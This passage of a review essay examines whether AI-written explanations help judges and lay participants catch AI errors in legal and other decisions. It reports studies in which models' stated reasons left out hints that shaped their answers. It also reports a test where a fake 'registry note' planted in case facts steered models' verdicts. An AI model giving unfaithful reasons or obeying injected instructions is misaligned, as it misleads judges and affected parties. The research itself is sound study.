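Unlike those predictors, newer language models write reasons for their answers, but the reasons often leave out something that influenced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes work by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In that work, the models seldom mentioned a hint even when it had clearly influenced their answer.

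Legal reasons allow a more specific test because they name the law that should settle the case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts fixed and changed the law. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then separately whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it names should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

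The seven publicly downloadable models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their outputs. Their verdicts changed with the authority in only 30% to 77% of cases on the human rights questions and a set of US Supreme Court questions. Part of this shortfall is legitimate, since two different articles can lead to the same verdict. The researchers therefore also tested six models on 12 questions about confidentiality agreements where the right answer was different for each clause. A perfect model would have changed its answer every time, but these models did so in 50% to 67% of cases.

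That result is less damaging than it looks because the models scored only 58% to 77% on this kind of question. A model could always apply the clause it names but get each question right only 70% of the time, with independent errors. Its answer would then change only when it got both questions right or both wrong, which would happen in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the clause from one that misreads it.

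In a narrower test, the researchers replaced only the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe." The models changed their choice of legal holding in at most 22% of cases, but they may have been able to choose correctly from the rest of the excerpt. The samples were small, usually 30 cases per model, and the models were much weaker than the best commercial ones. Still, these models cited the right authority almost automatically, so a judge who sees it in a draft can probably infer little about whether it affected the result.

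In *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators ran a similar test on facts. They edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases and checked whether the model's output changed as the law requires. The model responded correctly 60% of the time when trained on rationales that another model had written by working backward from the known judgment, and markedly more often when trained on rationales that worked forward from the facts.

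The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make a decision and explain it. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

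(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has produced 9 of the 30 points of possible improvement, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

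However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. None of the questions were about law. A court could use this method to audit a tool across thousands of cases, but a judge reading a single explanation can't tell whether it is misleading.

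### What lawyers rate when they rate an explanation

Other researchers ask lawyers to rate explanations. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024), three legal experts rated 25 explanations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for predicted judgments of the Supreme Court of India. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on clarity and on "linking," or how well the explanation connects to the outcome. When the model had only the facts, the averages were 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for linking. They rose to 3.73 and 4.27 when it also had the statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments, and was instructed to think step by step.

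Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, kept those two scales and added a third, usefulness to a legal professional. The Vichara system predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals and gives its reasons under fixed headings, such as facts, legal issues and applicable law. Three practicing advocates with seven to eight years' experience each rated 25 explanations from each of four language models running inside the system. The accuracy column below comes from a separate test on 3,044 appeals.

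| Model inside Vichara | Prediction accuracy | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

Mistral-7B was the least accurate of the four models, but the advocates rated its explanations second best on all three scales. A lawyer who chose between Mistral and Llama by the quality of their explanations would have picked the less accurate model.

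GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 out of 5 for linking, so the advocates withheld only about 3 of a possible 375 points across their 75 ratings. If the 25 explanations included the usual share of wrong predictions, about five defended the wrong outcome and still got nearly full marks. The advocates would still have followed their guidelines, which reserved the top mark for a coherent justification that clearly supports the *predicted* decision. A good argument for a wrong prediction meets that standard.

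The usefulness score is also an opinion. The advocates judged how helpful an explanation would be to a practitioner, but nobody used one to decide an appeal, and the study did not measure how often a reader would notice a wrong prediction or how long checking it would take. The three raters agreed substantially on every scale (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the scores reflect something these lawyers saw in the text.

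Vichara also used information that would not be available while an appeal is pending. It extracts the deciding court's determinations and reasons from the document of a decided case, then uses them for both the prediction and the explanation. The advocates were therefore partly rating a well-organized summary of what the court had already written. Nigam and colleagues avoided this by withholding the court's decision, which is closer to how a judge would use such a tool. However, their lower scores are not directly comparable because they used an older model.

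### A placebo for explanations

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-rated explanations help readers perform a task. They used their pipeline for putting Shapley shares into prose, which had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for text quality in previous work. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The experiment had no human participants and no legal content.

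The explanations did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount in any of the five experiments. When readers estimated how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with an explanation added. When they predicted how a forecast would change if some inputs changed, they scored 53.3% without the explanation and 57.9% with it. The uncertainty ranges were wide enough that a modest benefit remains possible.

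One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8%, respectively. The placebo raised confidence about as much as the real explanation did, although both increases were small and the placebo's fell just short of statistical significance. In two of the other experiments, explanations didn't affect confidence.

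The clearest result came from the last experiment, in which the researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past weeks, too low in winter and too high in summer. The readers judged whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. As in the example of the dropped charge, the explanations were faithful to a calculation that started from wrong inputs, and their fluency may have made the results look more normal. Lukassen and colleagues think this effect might be even stronger in people than in language models, but they did not test it.

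### Holding an AI clerk to legal doctrine

A human judge must justify decisions in terms of legal doctrine, the settled sequence of questions that courts ask when they apply a rule. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked whether the same duty could constrain an AI clerk. They worried that a model might introduce ideological bias, or that lawyers might write their submissions to manipulate it, and that a busy judge would miss both problems.

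Researchers gave seven model configurations short official summaries of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each had to predict whether the Court would find a violation and give reasons. The researchers varied how much legal doctrine each one received.

| What the model received | Agreement with the Court |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% |
| Facts and an outline of the Court's four-step test | 75% |
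| Facts and passages retrieved from the Court's guide to its case law | 80% |
| Facts and material retrieved from a structured map of the doctrine | 87% |
| Both kinds of retrieved material, side by side | 90% |
| Both kinds, combined into a plan for analyzing the case | 96% |

The outline told models how to structure their reasons, but its two-point gain was not statistically significant. Giving models relevant legal material helped a good deal. Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect, but this holds only for the conditions with retrieval. GPT-5 also contributed to the 96%, because it prepared the plan for every model, including weaker ones. The Court's guide dates from 2025, so if it discusses any of the 13 cases, some of the improvement came from looking up the answer.

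The test used only thirteen cases, and the averages hide large swings in individual models' results. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 85% agreement to 54% when given the retrieved passages. Some of the newer models might have seen the rulings in training, but the two whose training ended before the Court decided the cases also improved with retrieval, so memorized rulings can't explain the whole effect.

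The experiment included no deliberately biased model or manipulative submission and measured only agreement with the Court and the quality of the reasons, so it does not answer the question about bias and manipulation. Sadhu and colleagues tested manipulation by adding a fake "registry note" to the facts of human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation whatever the facts showed. Five models gave the ordered verdict in 73% to 96% of cases. Many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, which changed the verdict in 19% to 41%. The models were told to name the legal test they relied on. This did not prevent the manipulation, and without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the instruction reduced it.

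Engel and colleagues also checked whether better reasons went with correct predictions. Language models scored most of the quality measure, which included how well the reasons used precedent. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher quality score about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A judge would therefore have had only a weak signal of whether to trust a draft's conclusion from the quality of its reasoning, at least if the judge saw quality as those models did.

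### What a failed test settles

A technical test can refute a claim about the software without involving a judge. If a vendor claims that a prediction depended on the highlighted passages, but deleting every mention of those facts changes neither the prediction nor its confidence, the claim is false for that case. The *Vichara* ratings are similarly evidence against assuming that the model with the better-written reasons is the more accurate one.

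None of this establishes that a judge would be misled, since no judge used these explanations to decide a case.

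## Experiments with lay participants on catching AI errors

To test whether explanations help people reject bad advice, researchers need cases that the AI gets wrong. They can't plant such cases in a working court, so most of the evidence comes from students and from crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Usually some participants see only the AI's answer, and others see it with an explanation.

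Early experiments produced little evidence that explanations help people catch AI errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no more accurate on several tasks, including questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve people's accuracy. Wang and Yin (2021) compared several kinds of explanation on predicting recidivism and on a much less familiar task, predicting forest cover, and found that the benefits depended heavily on how much people thought they knew about the subject.

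A risk score can also shift people's judgment even when no explanation accompanies it. In an online experiment, participants rated the same 40 real Florida defendants after seeing scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument with a ten-point scale. The researchers had lowered the scores by three points for half the participants and raised them by three for the rest. The average rating was 3.88 among participants who saw lowered scores and 5.96 among those who saw raised scores. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust too little. When an explanation appears beside a score, the score may therefore have already influenced the person reading the explanation.

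### More agreement without more accuracy

Newer experiments test written explanations. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw only these, while the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

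Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, while extreme persuasion had a weaker effect. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time, so following it more should have helped. But the explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time and acceptance rises by 5 points for both, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

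Explanations had no clear effect on calibration, though extremely persuasive ones made people slower to decide. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested tone in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, rewriting the reasons for recidivism scores in formal, authoritative, casual and humorous styles. The effect on people's own risk ratings depended on who was reading, but the experiment did not measure whether those ratings became more accurate.

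*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They chose an answer and rated their confidence, then could revise after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the model.

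| | Before any AI help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate. Their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In trials where the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

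This is the clearest evidence from lay participants that explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but it is limited. Confidence rose by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale among 27 people. The explanation always came last, so some of the increase might have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time. Marusich and colleagues found no comparable effect on calibration, and two larger experiments discussed below, on parole and fact-checking, found no significant change in confidence.

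Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 other students, chosen so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten. They counted how often a student both rejected a wrong answer and found the right one, which is stricter than the error-detection rate because these puzzles have several options. Students with written explanations did this for 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave each option. The differences among the formats narrowly missed statistical significance.

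### Screening applications under pressure

One field experiment came closer to the conditions in courts, which often have to work through many files quickly. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals for an innovation competition. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers. The evaluators worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, the written reasons increased reliance on the AI.

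According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, the researchers used the judgment of four experts as the ground truth. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed that gain. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without the reasons, so the harm came from which recommendations they followed. The reasons made them especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* notes that some of those recommendations were wrong, and evaluators turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

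The four experts assessed early ideas, so their judgments are an uncertain standard. Still, a court testing a similar tool would have to count wrongful detentions separately from wrongful releases.

### Explanations that warn about bias

Some explanations are meant to make people suspicious of the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to decide parole cases based on altered Florida records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations, which they set to be right half the time, and the charts, which they generated from random numbers.

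Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The charts did not significantly change their confidence or how often they agreed with the AI (59% of the time without a chart and 57% with one). Exactly half the recommendations were right, so these averages imply that participants accepted about 49% of the wrong ones without a chart and 47% with one.

The researchers also report large gains in fairness. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white parole candidates was 27 points when they worked alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. But small samples can produce large gaps by chance, and participants made the fewest decisions when they worked alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter. However, participants who treated both groups the same and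 were right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions each, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures suggest that chance could explain most of the apparent gain.

People who notice bias don't necessarily correct it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) trained a loan model to be biased against women. One version used the applicant's gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, which can reveal gender when it is a women's college. Explanations that showed the influence of each fact helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. With either version, people who saw the explanations agreed more with the model's biased predictions.

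In the indirect case, where university stood in for gender, decisions became fairer when the researchers told participants that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. An earlier conviction can similarly stand in for race, so a judge could read an accurate list of risk factors and still miss a racial disparity.

### What the combined data show

Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which combined the results of many experiments. It found that people given explanations based on features or rules are often no more accurate than people given only the AI's prediction. The meta-analysis predates the current generation of language models.

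*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzed data from earlier experiments with 16 explanation conditions, 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. It compared AI advice that came with explanations to a method that collects the human and AI judgments independently and then combines them. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In one dataset, explanations made expert dermatologists no more accurate than advice alone, while the independent method added 3 percentage points. Experts can therefore also fail to benefit from explanations, although the analysis covers only a few tasks.

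Explanations have clearly improved accuracy in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed one in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. *Beyond AI advice* reports that people working alone did barely better than chance, identifying the fakes 51.1% of the time.

People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one are unlikely to catch many of the AI's mistakes. The explanations may have helped mainly by persuading them to rely on an AI that was more accurate than they were. Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as in the version of the hundred-case example where the AI was right 95 times.

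### When checking is worth the effort

People may accept wrong advice that they could have checked because checking takes effort and they decide, often reasonably, that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this account and tested it with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve unaided, an easily read explanation reduced over-reliance on the AI. Fok and Weld (2024) concluded that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

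A simple version of the account holds that a person checks a recommendation when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the person's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from letting the error through, and *c* is the time and effort of checking.

Suppose a court attorney uses AI recommendations to review debt claims. A missed error adds an hour of work later, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check takes 15 minutes if the attorney has to search the whole file, but only 2 minutes with a link to the right page.

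| What the attorney sees | Believed chance of error | Expected saving from a check | Time to check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 10% | 4.8 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Recommendation and link | 10% | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Recommendation and persuasive paragraph | 4% | 1.9 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Recommendation, paragraph and link | 4% | 1.9 minutes | 2 minutes | No |

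The link makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Adding the persuasive paragraph doesn't make checking any easier, but it lowers the attorney's estimate of the risk, which can stop the attorney from checking at all.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. The attorney loses an hour to extra work, while the debtor could lose thousands of dollars. An attorney who gives full weight to the debtor's loss would check in all four situations if there were time. With a long queue of cases, the same attorney might have to skip worthwhile checks.

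### Do the results fit?

The account fits the experiments in which explanations failed to help. The facts about a student don't reveal whether that student passed, so reading the explanation can't verify the prediction. The same is true of predictions about a defendant's future conduct. In the visual puzzles, all the information was on the screen, but to check a written explanation, participants had to match its descriptions of shapes and positions to the image.

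LSAT questions are easier to check because the question and the explanation are both verbal arguments that the reader can compare line by line. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten such questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, four of which were again wrong. Some students also saw ChatGPT-5's written explanation, some saw a human expert's, and others saw the probability the model gave to each option.

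| | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Complementary performance requires people using AI to be more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. Students who saw the explanations beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but the study had no group working without AI, so it can't establish the second condition. Even these students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

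The evidence for this account is weaker than the table suggests. The experts' explanations were also verbal and concerned the same questions, yet they helped much less. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found no gain from explanations on LSAT questions. Something besides ease of checking must matter, perhaps how clearly the explanation sets out the argument, since students rated the AI's explanations clearer than the experts'. Each group had only 20 students. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one is probably a copying mistake, though its follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups support the gain in accuracy.

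Kim and colleagues (2025) tested answers from a language model with and without explanations and sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions fits the account that people catch errors when checking is easy, since a reader can spot a contradiction with little effort. The effect of sources fits less well. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that people may have responded more to the reputation of the sources than to their content.

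Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Participants saw a claim, an AI verdict and the AI's stated certainty, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents with one click on the same screen. One group received no further explanation, another received reasons for the verdict, and a third received reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

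| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Making the evidence easy to reach seems to have led more people to open it, as the account predicts. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the share who followed outside links in earlier experiments. However, participants who were given written reasons opened less of the evidence. They may have taken the reasons as a summary of the documents or as a sign that the verdict was probably right.

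This reduced checking didn't significantly change participants' use of the AI's right or wrong verdicts. This may be partly because participants could decline a verdict without deciding whether it was false. Asking for more research counts as avoiding the AI's error, but a judge who must rule the same day often can't ask for more.

A result from Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, seems to conflict with this account. They pooled data from 242 people who judged loan and job applications. Some saw how each fact about the applicant had affected the AI's prediction, and others saw a more general description of the model's rules. The case-specific explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right.

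When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, case-specific explanations reduced over-reliance among people who reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking and increased it among those who reported more. The account would predict the reverse, because people who enjoy thinking should find checking less of a burden. This finding rests on only 133 decisions and was barely statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that careful people are safe from persuasive explanations.

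The results support a narrower version of the account, in which easier checking helps people catch errors when they can compare the answer with something they can read. Even then, an explanation can change how suspicious they feel, which can work against the checking it makes easier.

### How different is a court?

A crowdworker has less training than a judge and much less at stake. In the parole experiment, participants made 56 decisions in about an hour. Judges usually have more information, may have to give reasons and can be reversed on appeal. In a contested case, opposing lawyers also have a strong incentive to find mistakes. None of these experiments included an opponent, so they may understate how often a court would catch an AI's error in such a case. They more closely resemble uncontested work such as default judgments.

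Other differences could make judges worse at catching errors. Marusich and colleagues told participants whether each decision was right, which gave them a chance to learn when the AI failed. A judge may never learn that a finding was wrong. Accepting recommendations can also become a habit with long use, which experiments lasting under an hour can't measure.

The results are hard to apply mainly because the AI was wrong so often. It was right about 70% of the time in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 60% in the LSAT experiment, and 50% in the parole and fact-checking experiments. Those error rates are plausible for risk scores, since COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly about 65% of the time in the Florida data. But they are far too high to represent tasks on which current language models do well, as GPT-5 did in the car-accident case.

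Researchers use high AI error rates so that they can measure how often participants catch errors without collecting thousands of decisions. Estimating the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 independent cases in which the AI is wrong. That requires 250 decisions if the AI is wrong 40% of the time, but 5,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice. In the earlier example, an attorney who has learned that only 2% of recommendations are wrong would expect to save about one minute by checking, so checking no longer seems worthwhile, even with a link that cuts it to two minutes. Psychologists have found a related effect in visual searches, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A better model may also make its remaining mistakes on harder cases, which a person is less likely to get right.

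None of the experiments above tested people with an AI that was wrong only a few times in a hundred, so the size of this effect in legal work is unknown. An AI that makes fewer errors also gives people fewer chances to be misled. If the LSAT students had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 98% of the time, those who saw its explanations would have been right about 88% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who saw only its answers. Nearly all of that gain would come from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The students who saw explanations would still be about 10 points less accurate than the AI alone, mostly because they would reject some of its correct answers.

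For a court, that gain in average accuracy could hide a serious problem. If a tool gives the wrong recommendation in 2% of 30,000 cases a year because it misreads one kind of document, it makes 600 errors. Reviewers who see one error in every fifty files may treat each as an isolated mistake, even though all 600 have the same cause.

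## Experiments on explanation length and comprehension

A longer explanation gives a judge more exceptions and contrary evidence to consider, but it takes more time to read. Whether the extra length helps the judge understand depends on what "understand" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

The toy pretrial score is 6 for a defendant with a past failure to appear and a pending charge. A researcher would test recall by taking the explanation away and asking the judge which two facts it gave. The researcher would test prediction by asking what the score would be without the pending charge, and error detection by showing the judge a score that counts a charge the prosecutor has already dropped and seeing whether the judge objects. The fourth measure is the judge's rating of how well they understand the score.

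Length can affect recall, inference, error detection and confidence differently. Each added fact is one more to remember. The full scoring rule lets a judge work out that the score would be 3 without the charge, while a one-line summary does not. Extra detail can make a mistake easier or harder to notice. A long, orderly text can also make readers feel well informed when they have learned nothing that helps them decide.

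### Recalling the text

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a reading experiment with 4,563 participants and 31 texts, including legal passages. Participants read either the original text or a version that a language model had simplified while trying to keep the content. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions overall, and 3.5 points higher on the legal texts. Participants who couldn't look back at the text scored up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they had read. Keeping an explanation on the screen while the judge decides may therefore matter more than simplifying it.

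The experiment tested simpler wording rather than length itself, and its questions covered the text's content, not its accuracy. A judge could answer every such question about a mistaken explanation correctly and still accept the mistake.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

The best evidence on length itself comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 301 people in the United States each read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, which is the probability a model internally assigns to its answer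 and which participants never saw. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the chosen questions.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three degrees of certainty ("not sure," "somewhat sure" and "sure"). The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for the long explanations and told it to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The third length was only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the median short one had 24 to 34, and the bare statement had 9.

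Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. But the added text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more probable 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. The data moderately favored no real difference between the two. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers took length as a sign of quality without examining the content.

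Both figures are low partly because of the design. The researchers varied the tone regardless of how sure the model was, so "I am sure" introduced wrong answers as well as right ones. Going from 9 words to about 30 also added a reason as well as length. The comparison of short and long explanations is the cleaner test, and it showed a smaller but still well-supported effect on confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured the gap between people's confidence and the model's. Calibration error here is the average difference between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, taken across groups of answers with similar stated probabilities. The table also gives the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer got the higher probability.

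| | Model's own confidence | People with default explanations | People with wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o: calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-3.5: pairs ranked correctly | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
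| PaLM 2: pairs ranked correctly | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o: pairs ranked correctly | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

The models' confidence helped identify doubtful answers, but their default explanations conveyed little of this information. The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on answers to which the model assigned a low probability and "I am sure" on those to which it assigned a high one. The researchers simulated this by returning to the second experiment and keeping only the responses where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points, still below the original 26.4.

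Better-calibrated confidence did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate. Participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. They could learn that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it, whereas a judge with the case file can at least look further.

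### Predicting a model and correcting it

Before language models wrote explanations, researchers studied length and complexity with rules and formulas. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used lists of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed from them, or worked out whether changing one fact would change the result. The team recruited 900 people but analyzed responses from 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

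Newly defined concepts slowed readers most, by around 20 seconds. Longer explanations added around 10 seconds, and repeated terms added a few seconds at most. Readers were also faster when a rule spelled out a concept in full than when the explanation defined it separately and then used its name. A debt tool might therefore do better to write "filed within four years of the last payment" each time than to define a "timeliness condition" and report that the claim meets it, even if the label saves words.

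None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues set no tight deadline and told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants could compensate for the complexity by reading more slowly. A judge with a full calendar may not have time to do this, and the same complexity might then cause mistakes.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, measuring separately how well people could predict a model's output and how well they could correct its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some saw the formula with its weights, and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices. In the first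 experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. The apartment was invented and had no true sale price, but people working without the formula valued it lower. People who could see the formula corrected its price less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. A second experiment with typical US prices gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from its price.

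Two further experiments suggest why. When participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants saw an on-screen message that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details had distracted participants from the apartment itself.

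A pretrial points table is a small, visible formula of the same type. A judge can use it to predict exactly how the score would change without a missed hearing and still overlook that the defendant missed it because he was in the hospital.

### Feeling that one understands

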